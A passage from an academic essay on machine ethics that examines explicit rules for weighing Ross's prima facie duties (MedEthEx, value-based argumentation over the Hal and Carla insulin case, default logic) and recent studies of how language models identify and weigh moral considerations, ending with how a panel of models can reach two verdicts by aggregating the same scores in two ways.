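A model that plays the senior colleague has a weaker claim to decide for that person than a lawyer has for a client or a relative has for an unconscious patient. A client chooses the lawyer who accepts a settlement for them, and can dismiss that lawyer. A relative who agrees to treatment usually knows the patient and has to answer for the decision. The model has only a few sentences about the colleague to go on, and the colleague may not know that it exists.

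An agent's acceptance might still predict what the stakeholder would accept, but none of these experiments tested that. Researchers could put the same proposals to people who have been in these positions and record how often their answers match the agents'. Zohny similarly asks who decides whether a persona is representative, and proposes that experts review the personas. A panel of philosophers could review a persona that stands for Kantian ethics, but the reviewers of one that speaks for disabled people would have to include disabled people, who also disagree among themselves.

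Even a model that perfectly predicted what a stakeholder would say could not consent on their behalf. Suppose Ruth calls her friend from the scene of the accident, and the friend tells her to stay and help. The friend has released Ruth from her duty to keep the appointment. If a model speaking for the friend gives the same answer, Ruth still has that duty. She has learned at most that her friend probably won't mind, which is a reason to think breaking the promise would do little harm.

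Some stakeholders cannot be asked for consent, such as the future pedestrian in the self-driving car scenario, who is no particular person. An agent speaking for pedestrians can still point out a danger to them that the engineer has overlooked, and the other agents should judge that argument on its merits. The agent's final vote adds nothing to the argument, because the agent cannot consent on a pedestrian's behalf.

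## Programs that weigh prima facie duties by an explicit rule

The stakeholder agents in Cooper and Velásquez's debates could agree on a proposal without stating how much each party's claim should count. Ross left such weighing to judgement, but researchers in machine ethics, who try to build ethical behaviour into computers, wrote explicit rules for it long before language models could discuss a case. Two of their systems are small enough to check by hand.

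### A patient who refuses an antibiotic

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) started with addition, the easiest rule to program. Users of their program, JEREMY, enter how much pleasure or displeasure an act would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the results. But a program that follows this rule can recommend killing one person to save five, so the researchers turned to Ross's prima facie duties.

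They objected that Ross tells people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, which lets them rationalise whatever they want to do. They also called his theory inconsistent, since one duty can make an act right while another makes the same act wrong. This misreads Ross, because in his theory an act can be prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another. Rawls's complaint that the theory is incomplete is fairer.

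Their later program MedEthEx supplies a method for resolving one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on anyone. Three duties matter here, and each act gets a score for each of them:

- Non-maleficence runs from +2, if the act will probably prevent severe harm, to −2, if it will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented.
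- Beneficence runs from +2, if the act will probably improve the patient's quality of life a great deal, to −2, if the other act would have done so.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous and +2 for accepting one that is.

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, and if pain, irrational fears or passing values are not driving the decision.

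In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic is almost certain to cure his infection, and he will probably die without it.

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Difference (accept minus try again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

Two of the three duties strongly favour trying again, but the ethicists decided to accept the refusal because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

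MedEthEx learned its rule from this case and three others.

| Patient | Non-maleficence difference | Beneficence difference | Autonomy difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug for the symptoms of a virus because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
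| Refuses simple surgery on a facial growth, probably because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

The researchers also gave the program each case with the two acts swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. They used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit every right example and no wrong one. Let ΔN, ΔB and ΔA be the differences in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy between a first act and a second. Leaving out limits that every case satisfies, the first act is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

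1. ΔA ≥ 3
2. ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
3. ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
4. ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

For accepting the religious refusal, ΔA is 3, so line 1 is true. For trying again, ΔA is −3 and no line is true, so the verdict is to accept the refusal.

Suppose the same patient refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy and ΔA falls to 2. Accepting the refusal no longer satisfies any line of the rule. Trying again gives differences of 4, 4 and −2, which satisfy line 3, so the verdict changes to trying again.

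Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to either some avoidable harm or the loss of a large benefit.

### What four cases can teach

Harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two, so there are 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues count it in favour of their approach that four cases gave them a rule for the other 14. But the problem was easier than those numbers suggest, because autonomy always favours accepting a refusal and the other two duties never do. Once the program has learned to accept every fully autonomous refusal, it only has to learn how much harm or lost benefit justifies trying again in the remaining cases.

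The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The researchers chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more about medicine than about other fields. So the program can reproduce expert opinion where experts agree, but that doesn't show the experts are right.

Entering the scores requires much of the moral judgement, and the program cannot check whether that judgement is right. Someone who regards the patient's religious belief as a settled value would enter +2 for autonomy, and the worker should then let him refuse. Someone who regards it as an irrational fear would enter +1, and the worker should try again to persuade him.

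A later survey, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describes MedEthEx as choosing the act with the largest weighted sum of scores. That cannot be right, since no weighted sum of these scores gives all four verdicts. In the chemotherapy case, two points each of non-maleficence and beneficence outweigh two points of autonomy. If the duties had fixed weights, four points of each would outweigh four points of autonomy, and therefore also three. But in the antibiotic case, three points of autonomy outweigh four of each. With weights w that are not negative, these two conditions contradict each other:

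2w_N + 2w_B > 2w_A

3w_A > 4w_N + 4w_B

Anderson and colleagues themselves wrote that linear weights are not expressive enough.

The difficulty is partly due to the scale, however. If a fully autonomous refusal scored 9 instead of 2, a weighted sum with weights of 6 for non-maleficence, 3 for beneficence and 4 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, accepting would win by 40 to 36. The four cases therefore rule out a weighted sum of the original scores, but not weighted sums in general.

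The learned rule itself can give contradictory answers, a fault that the 18 cases cannot reveal. For example, a patient might leave a decision about an operation to the doctor, so the autonomy scores are equal. The operation would greatly improve the patient's life but cause some avoidable harm. Operating scores −1 for non-maleficence and +2 for beneficence, and not operating scores +1 and −2. Line 3 then makes not operating preferable, but line 4 makes operating preferable.

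This happens because non-maleficence and beneficence never conflicted in any of the cases. Anderson and colleagues take the learned rule as support for Ross's view that the duty not to harm is the stricter of the two. Under the rule, a small harm is enough to justify trying again, whereas a loss of benefit must be large. But a case in which the two duties conflict would be a much better test of which is stricter, and the rule gives no usable answer there. The researchers planned to try the rule on other dilemmas and revise it whenever a new case showed a mistake.

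### Hal takes Carla's insulin

The second system replaces scores with arguments that attack each other. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed describing a dispute by a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, ignoring everything else about them. His definitions pick out the sets of arguments that a person could reasonably accept together:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it.
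- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that outside argument.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if anyone added more arguments to it.

A dispute can have several preferred extensions, and Dung's definitions give no reason to choose between them. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), added the values that the arguments promote and a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds, or in his terms one argument defeats another, under this condition:

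A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and B's value does not rank above A's.

An attack between two arguments that promote the same value therefore always succeeds. To find what someone should accept, we apply Dung's definitions again but count only the attacks that succeed under that person's ranking.

Bench-Capon's example comes from the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who also has diabetes. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation. Four arguments bear on them:

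- a: Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. (life)
- b: A person who infringes someone's property rights must compensate the owner. (property)
- c: Hal should be able to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. (life)
- d: The law does not accept even starvation as a defence against theft. (property)

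Argument b attacks a, c attacks b, d attacks c, and a attacks d, so the attacks form a circle.

Suppose life ranks above property. Then b's attack on a fails, and a defeats d. Nothing now defeats c, and c defeats b. The accepted arguments are a and c, so Hal was justified and does not have to compensate Carla.

If property ranks above life, c's attack on b fails, so b stands and defeats a. With a gone, d stands and defeats c. The facts and arguments are the same as before, but the accepted arguments are now b and d, so Hal is in the wrong if he cannot pay.

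Without a ranking, both {a, c} and {b, d} are preferred extensions. *Value-based Argumentation* explains that a more cautious standard would accept neither side of such a dilemma. Values are meant to give a reason for choosing one side, but they do not show that someone who ranks them the other way is mistaken. Bench-Capon accepts this in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), writing that the role of argument is to persuade when neither party can be proved wrong.

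### A verdict that no ranking changes

The four arguments leave out the danger to Carla, who may come home and need the insulin. Bench-Capon therefore adds two more arguments, both about life:

- e: Hal endangered Carla's life by using her insulin.
- f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's.

Argument e attacks a, and f attacks c. Argument b attacks e, since replacing the insulin would remove the danger, and a attacks f.

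If life ranks first, b's attack on e fails, so e stands. It defeats a, because both promote life. With a defeated, d and f stand, and f defeats c. Nothing then defeats b. If property ranks first, b stands at once and defeats both a and e, which again leaves d and f standing and c defeated. Under both rankings, b, d and f survive, and Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it.

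Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it survives under every ranking. The term is too strong, because the result still depends on someone's decisions about which arguments to include and which ones attack which. Bench-Capon's own variations show how much those decisions matter.

| Version | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments a to d | a, c | b, d |
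| Carla may need the insulin (adds e, f) | b, d, e, f | b, d, f |
| Carla is a pharmacist without diabetes (adds f only) | a, c | b, d, f |
| The pharmacist's customers may need it (adds f, g, h, k) | b, d, f, g, k | b, d, f, k |

In the last version, g is the argument that Hal endangered another diabetic who relies on Carla's shop. The reply, h, is that Carla has plenty in stock, and k is the objection that Hal could not have known this. Each new fact changes whether the ranking decides the verdict. The more serious conflict is between two lives, but someone who stopped after four arguments would think the case was about life against property.

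Ranking life above property cannot settle that conflict. In the six-argument version, arguments a and c fail under both rankings, so if Hal is too poor to replace the insulin, he has to leave it and die.

*Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* also points out that each argument in Bench-Capon's system promotes only one value, and proposes a version that allows several. This might help with argument b. Replacing the insulin protects Carla's property and possibly her life, but b is labelled only as an argument about property, so someone who puts life first has to reject it as an answer to e. If b counted as an argument about life, e would drop out, but b, d and f would still survive, so the label matters little here.

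### The cost of adding detail

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, later built a much fuller model of the case. They recorded whether Hal and Carla each had insulin, had money and were alive, and replaced the two values with four: Hal's life, Carla's life, and the freedom that money gives each of them. This produced 13 arguments. The next table gives the verdicts for a neutral observer who knows all the facts, treats Hal and Carla equally and ranks life above freedom.

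| Who has money? | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | He cannot |
| Only Carla | Yes | He cannot |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either choice is acceptable |

Hal does not know whether Carla has money. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay for it, because she might not be able to buy more. If he has none, Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it morally excusable, even though it turns out to be wrong if Carla has no money either. They think it would be too much to ask Hal to die to spare Carla an expense she may be able to afford.

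So if Hal is poor, he may now take the insulin, or at least has an excuse for taking it, whereas in the six-argument version he had to leave it. Life still ranks above the other concerns, so the difference comes from what the model includes, mainly Carla's money and the fact that Hal doesn't know about it.

According to Dyoub and colleagues, the logician Marek Sergot held that the argumentation framework does not work well for this dilemma and does not scale. They don't report his reasons, but the fuller model suggests what they might be. Each person can be in six states, which makes 36 combinations for Hal and Carla and would make 216 with a third person. Two people with two values each allow 24 strict rankings, and three people would allow 720. The model also seems to let Hal buy insulin when the story rules that out. The researchers had to add another fact before they could run it as a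 simulation.

The objection is weaker against the simple version, which needed only six arguments. Much of the growth comes from describing every situation the people could end up in, and less of it from the attacks between arguments.

Sergot's alternative uses defeasible conditional imperatives, instructions that apply under a stated condition unless a stronger one overrides them. For Hal, one might be "If you will die without insulin, take what you can find", and a stronger one might be "If taking it would kill its owner, leave it". Each instruction includes only the facts it depends on, so nobody has to list all 36 combinations. Somebody still has to think of every exception and decide which instruction is stronger, and those tasks involve most of the moral difficulty. Language models can now save labour by writing out the arguments in a case and the attacks between them, but a person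 still has to check the result.

### Reasons as rules with exceptions

The philosopher John Horty also treats reasons as rules that others can override. In his logic, a reason is a default rule, which leads from a fact to an obligation unless a stronger rule prevents it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, used this logic in a simulated robot that learns by trial and error to deliver a package. It has to cross a narrow bridge over dangerous water. It may meet people on the bridge, and it may see people who have fallen in. Two rules could guide it:

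- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

When two rules conflict, the robot follows the one with higher priority. It learns the rules and their priority from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by its work. If the robot passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds that as a rule. For testing, Dargasz used a program as the judge.

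This priority holds between two specific rules, whereas Bench-Capon ranks general values, so it is easier to correct one comparison without disturbing others. But the priority applies wherever the same facts recur. Dargasz suggests that a robot that puts rescue first could justifiably push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Ross would probably object, since he thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to help them. Much would also depend on whether the person on the bridge could survive the fall, which neither rule covers. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

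Default rules and argumentation may differ less than they seem to. In *Prioritised Default Logic as Rational Argumentation*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues proved that an argumentation system could reach conclusions matching those of another prioritised default logic, Gerhard Brewka's, so the choice between the two approaches is partly a choice of notation.

### Ross gave no fixed ranking

A follower of Ross could object that any fixed rule misrepresents the duties, because their relative strength varies from case to case.

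This counts most against ranking whole values. Suppose keeping Ruth's promise falls under fidelity and helping at the accident falls under beneficence. If beneficence ranks first, Ruth should break her promise in order to save lives, but she should also leave a friend waiting for a promised lift to hospital to help someone with a sprained wrist. If fidelity ranks first, she should keep her appointment for coffee rather than save lives. Neither ranking fits both cases. Bench-Capon could divide the values more finely and put saving a life above a lift to hospital, and that above treating a sprain. But with enough divisions, the ranking becomes a list of verdicts that somebody has already reached.

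MedEthEx does better because its scores have degrees, so autonomy can outweigh a small benefit but be outweighed by a large one. Anderson and colleagues also have a good general reply, which is that they claim to have found only a rule for one kind of dilemma, not a ranking for all of ethics. They derived the rule from particular verdicts and would revise it in light of others. But Ross had only limited confidence in particular verdicts, while MedEthEx answers without qualification whether a case is easy or close.

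### Do duties add up?

Another objection concerns any method that totals separate contributions. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised the assumption that each factor in a case makes its own contribution to the moral status of an act, independently of the others. A weighted sum makes exactly this assumption:

total for an act = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the act's score on a duty and w is that duty's weight. Raising one score by a point changes the total by the same amount, whatever the other scores are.

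Pushing a stranger off a ledge is normally far worse than failing to warn them about the edge. If the stranger is trying to kill you, both may be permissible, and the difference between them seems to matter much less. A rule that adds up the weights of duties would have to give that difference its full weight even in self-defence.

A defender of addition can reply that the gap between the two acts does stay at full size. Self-defence might add so much that both acts pass the threshold for permissibility, which would hide the gap. To test this, we could ask people how much worse one act is than the other, not just whether each is permissible. If the gap shrinks in cases of self-defence, simple addition is wrong even where it gives the right yes-or-no verdicts.

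MedEthEx illustrates both sides of this dispute. Its learned rule is not additive, because preventable harm affects the verdict only when the refusal is not fully autonomous. The weighted sum with the new scale matched it in all 18 cases, but only because harm scores stop at 2. If the scale went up to 3 for an especially terrible death, the two methods would disagree. In the antibiotic case, the sum would favor challenging a fully autonomous refusal by 48 to 40, while the rule as Anderson and colleagues state it in words would still require the worker to accept it.

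### Can a reason change direction?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that a consideration must always count on the same side. In an example from *Moral Reasons* (1993), you borrow a book and then discover that the lender stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy holds that here it gives you none, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. In other cases a consideration can count on the opposite side. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes torture worse.

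A defender of fixed duties can reply that the example describes the duty too loosely. If the duty is to return things to whoever has a right to them, it favours the library from the start. This works for the book, but it adds a condition to the duty. Other cases may require further conditions, and Dancy doubts that the list would ever be complete.

Suppose Ruth's friend caused the accident and wants a lift to escape. One person might give the promise a low score for fidelity, another might give it zero, and a third might say that helping the friend escape counts against driving. They could all reach the same verdict, but none could find the score by looking at the promise alone.

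Some formal systems can represent such changes, although somebody still has to notice them. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty lets one rule exclude another from consideration, so the theft can remove the reason to return the book instead of outweighing it. In *Arguments about Values* (2013), Verheij proposed a version of value-based argumentation in which people can argue about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value. Prakken has argued more generally that a model of preferences must specify the structure of the arguments.

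### Scoring one duty at a time

A procedure that scores duties separately needs to show each scorer the whole case. If one model reads only about Ruth's promise and another only about the victims' injuries, neither will know that the friend is running away. When a fact changes, the scorer should reconsider every duty, including those not mentioned in the new information.

But a scorer who has read everything can more easily choose the verdict first and pick scores to suit it. To check for this, different people or models can do the scoring without knowing which rule will combine the scores. If their scores still lead to the verdict that most of them would have given directly, the rule at least describes how they judge. If the two verdicts often differ, either the rule or the direct verdicts need to be reconsidered.

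The rule for combining scores must also allow conditions, such as ignoring harm to a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous. Even if a set of weights works for refusals of treatment, that is no evidence that it will work in Ruth's case. Both involve beneficence, but the duties may interact differently in hers.

Anderson and colleagues wanted their program to advise people and to pass difficult decisions back to them. A weighted sum is poorly suited to passing decisions back, because it picks a winner in every case except an exact tie, even when the case is very different from those used to set the weights. The learned rule's contradictory answers about the operation could be more useful, since they show that the cases it was learned from did not cover the conflict. But the program has to test both operating and not operating to detect the contradiction. If it stopped at the first act that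 satisfied the rule, its advice would depend on which it tested first.

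## Language models that list considerations and weigh them

MedEthEx relied on a person to score each duty. A language model can read the case and score the duties itself. Researchers have begun to test how well language models perform each step of weighing, mostly with one model at a time.

### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios, each with its own marking scheme. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote the schemes, with at least 20 criteria for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something essential to a good answer to −3 for something seriously harmful. A second expert reviewed every scheme.

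In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas has its only chance this season to collect medical data, but its most reliable climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points each for weighing at least two competing values, considering that illness in the strongest climber could mean danger for the others, and reaching a clear conclusion. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

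To check that the schemes did not favour either conclusion, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect, so there was no sign of bias. The researchers then tested 14 models on 500 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the models satisfied. A model satisfies a criterion with a negative weight by avoiding the fault it describes.

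| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Logical reasoning, including how considerations interact | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The paper's text gives lower averages for logic (41.5) and harmlessness (77.5), but the results for individual models match the averages in the table.

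The researchers conclude that models are good at avoiding harm but poor at integrating considerations. The climbing scheme gives reason to doubt so sharp a contrast. Both of its harmlessness criteria describe faults, so an empty response would satisfy them. All seven of its logic criteria require the model to mention a consequence or risk, such as the loss of grant funding, but none requires it to say which consideration is stronger. A model that scores low on logic under this scheme may have overlooked considerations rather than weighed them badly. Other schemes may test weighing better, since the experts' instructions for the logic category mentioned priorities and weights.

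The scores are also based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, not on the answer. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers generally had only a summary of that reasoning. Longer reasoning has more chances to satisfy a criterion, which may be why GPT-5-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5 in all five categories. After an adjustment for length, models with better reasoning tended to give better answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

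In 150 further cases, the researchers told the models to reason from a particular ethical theory. The models did best with Kantian ethics (65.9 per cent) and utilitarianism (64.8), and worst with contractarianism (56.7), which derives moral rules from agreements that would benefit everyone. The five theories tested did not include Ross's, so these results don't show how well models reason from several prima facie duties at once.

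### Finding what matters in an untidy story

The climbing scenario ends with the question of whether to push on for the sake of research or turn back for a team member's safety, so the model doesn't have to identify the conflict. People who need advice may not have identified it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the conflict themselves.

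One study split moral competence into five steps: finding the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a verdict and noticing missing information. For the weighting step, each model divided 100 points among the features it had found. The six models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all of which now have successors.

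The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Members of the public also responded to them, and the researchers picked the best human response to each. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each step. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes adapted from everyday stories. These vignettes avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, professional philosophers responded too.

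The next table lists the models that differed significantly from the members of the public. The percentages, calculated from the published estimates, show how often a rater would be expected to prefer the model's response.

| Step | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek 54%, Claude 53% | DeepSeek 47%, Gemini 45%, Claude 41% |
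| Weighting them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Gemini 46%, Claude 42% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a verdict | Llama 55% | None |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini above 50% |

Kilov and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing out that published vignettes contain few irrelevant details, so the models have little to filter out. The models may also have seen the published vignettes in training. The new vignettes removed both advantages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing the models on two versions of each new story, one with the irrelevant details and one without, would separate them.

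GPT-4o did no worse than the members of the public, but the researchers had used it to rewrite the new vignettes, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

The raters are also a weak standard. They did not rate the philosophers above the public on any step. Philosophers may have no special skill with everyday cases, or people without training may not recognise that skill. On average, 72 to 73 per cent of raters agreed on the better response, but with roughly nine to twelve raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of a little over 60 per cent.

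The models had more trouble finding features than giving reasons for the ones they found. This is the most useful result for a panel, because one member can point out features that another has missed.

### Does a list of values help?

Giving a model a list of values might seem an easy way to stop it overlooking something. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with 12 open models on four sets of moral questions. They compared four prompts:

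- give only an answer
- reason freely, then answer
- reason from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and from care ethics, then answer
- reason from first principles, starting with basic definitions and assumptions, then answer

Free reasoning raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over giving only an answer, the values and care ethics raised it by 3.7, and first principles raised it by 7.3. Giving the model a list of values and an ethical theory therefore raised accuracy only 0.1 points more than letting it reason in its own way.

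Some models also did worse on particular tests, which the averages don't show. On the ETHICS dataset's questions about duties, the prompt with values raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 64.3 to 75.9 per cent, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 62.4 to 57.6. First principles helped on most of the tests, but Olmo-32B's score fell from 75.4 to 73.2 per cent on Value Kaleidoscope, a set of questions about how particular values bear on a situation.

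Chakraborty and colleagues had chosen the two structured prompts by trying many alternatives on two of the 12 models, using the same four sets of questions, so the chosen prompts' scores are probably a little too high. They tried eight ethical theories, including Ross's pluralism, and paired each with each of four value systems. The winning pair, which included care ethics, averaged 62.7 per cent, and the pairing of moral foundations theory with duty-based ethics averaged 62.3. That gap is much smaller than the variation between datasets, so care ethics may have won by luck.

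Accuracy here means matching the dataset's label. In one published example, a model matched the label with both simple prompts but with neither structured prompt, although it justified its answers coherently. The researchers suspect that it applied the values too rigidly and neglected the relationships between the people involved. A reader who disagreed with the label might think the longer reasoning had improved the answer.

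### Models write the arguments and a formula gives the verdict

In all these tests, a model can choose its verdict first and then write a weighing that supports it. Some recent systems instead use a formula to compute the verdict from arguments that language models write. The models also identify which arguments support or attack others and estimate how strong each one is. The argumentation frameworks that Dung introduced accept or reject each argument outright, but many of these systems give each one a strength between 0 and 1.

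One common formula starts from β, the strength of a claim before anyone has argued about it. If the attacking arguments have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and the supporting arguments have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the balance is:

g = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The claim's final strength is β + (1 − β)g if g is positive and β + βg if g is negative. The program accepts the claim if this strength is at least 0.5.

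In the version of Ruth's case with a sprained wrist and a friend waiting for a lift to hospital, the claim that Ruth should stop starts at β = 0.5. The victim's pain supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and the promised lift attacks it with a strength of 0.7. The balance is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which lowers the claim to 0.45, so Ruth should drive on. If a model adds that nobody else at the scene can help, with a strength of 0.3, the balance becomes 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.02. This raises the claim to 0.51, so Ruth should stop.

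The starting strength, β, also affects the verdict. With β at 0.6 and only the first two arguments, the claim ends at 0.54 and Ruth should stop. Whoever sets β can therefore decide a close case before reading any arguments.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) gave a language model the transcript of a debate or discussion and had it write further arguments from each speaker's point of view and estimate how strong the arguments were. A second model, built to return probabilities instead of text, set the starting strength. The table shows accuracy over 2,186 questions, using the two-level version of each formal method.

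| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.4% |
| Language model answers five times, majority wins | 76.4% |
| Probability model answers directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier formal method | 64.6% |
| New method, with a starting strength from the probability model | 78.4% |
| New method, with a starting strength of 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Language model reads the new method's arguments and decides | 73.9% |

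With a neutral starting strength, the new method did barely better than plain prompting. Most of its advantage came from including the probability model's direct answer. Adding the arguments to that answer gained 1.4 points, or about 31 more correct answers. The arguments helped mainly in uncertain cases. Where the probability model was at least 80 per cent confident, the formula corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33.

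The last row is more favourable to formal rules. A language model that judged directly from the same arguments did worse than the formula. It reached only 75.1 per cent even when Han and colleagues also gave it the links between the arguments, their strengths and the starting strength.

The researchers tested whether the system could predict who won a debate, whether a reply changed someone's mind, which side the United States Supreme Court favoured, or what Wikipedia editors did with an article. None of these tasks required a moral verdict. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, for example, the system only had to predict which side gained more support from the audience.

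Han and colleagues also tested formal methods on fact-checking. On one set of claims, an earlier method, ArgRAG, scored 68.7 per cent, against 78.2 per cent for a language model that simply read the same ten pieces of evidence. A new method, which used formal rules only when some of the evidence failed a test, beat the plain model in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

### Which argument made the difference?

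A formula can also show what a verdict depended on. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several models act as experts, proposing answers and writing arguments for and against them. A coordinating model sets the starting strengths, and a formula picks the strongest answer. The program can then delete one argument and calculate again. If it deleted the argument that nobody else can help, the strength of the claim that Ruth should stop would fall from 0.51 back to 0.45, so the verdict depended on that argument. This explains the calculation, but not why a model gave the argument a strength of 0.3.

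The coordinating model also judges the answers itself after reading a condensed transcript that omits the arguments' strengths. If it prefers a different answer from the formula's and is confident enough, the program looks for a single argument whose removal would make the formula produce that answer, and may then remove it and change the verdict. Jin and colleagues limit how much this can alter the other strengths, but the weighing can still be overridden by an overall judgement from the same model that supplied the starting strengths.

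*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares formal rules with priority-weighted synthesis, in which a coordinating model merges competing demands according to their importance. Its cases are about software requirements. In one, an agent responsible for safety wants a self-driving car to have 500 milliseconds to cross-check its sensors, and an agent responsible for efficiency objects that the car has only 30. Merging the demands might produce a limit of 100 milliseconds, with no record of which concern took priority.

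Under the formal rule, the safety agent can refine its proposal. It suggests a quick check within 30 milliseconds and a thorough one within 500 milliseconds. The refinement counts as an attack on both the original proposal and the objection. Since nothing attacks the refinement, the program accepts it and records the reason.

Independent raters gave these justifications an average score of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for those from the merging method. The two methods preserved the intended meaning of the requirements about equally well. These results are good evidence that the method produces a clearer record, but not that it leads to better decisions. The rule accepts any refinement that nobody challenges, whatever its quality. It works well in Ruth's case if someone suggests calling a taxi for the friend. If the friend has no other way to get to hospital, the program could still accept a poor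 proposal that no agent challenged.

### Three models, one rule and two verdicts

The studies that tested weighing on moral cases used models working alone. The systems that combine arguments from several models, such as ARGORA and ArgRE, do not have the models score prima facie duties. None of this work therefore tests a panel of models that weighs the duties in a moral case together, but such a panel would face a problem that would remain even with better models.

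Suppose models A, B and C consider the case of the sprained wrist and the lift to hospital. They score each duty, add up the scores on each side and choose the side with the higher total. Adding scores is open to Kagan's objections, but it keeps the example simple. All three give helping the victim a score of 5. Keeping the promise and helping the friend both favour driving on. Each model gives each of these two duties a score of 3 if it judges the duty strong and 1 if it judges the duty weak.

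| | Keeping the promise | Helping the friend | Total for driving on | Helping the victim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Drive on |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Stop |
| Model C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Stop |
| Majority score for each duty | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Drive on |

Two of the three models judge that Ruth should stop. Two of the three rate the promise as strong, and two of the three rate the friend's need as strong. If the panel instead votes on each duty and adds up the majority scores, the verdict is that Ruth should drive on. The two verdicts differ even though all three models used the same rule and none made a mistake.

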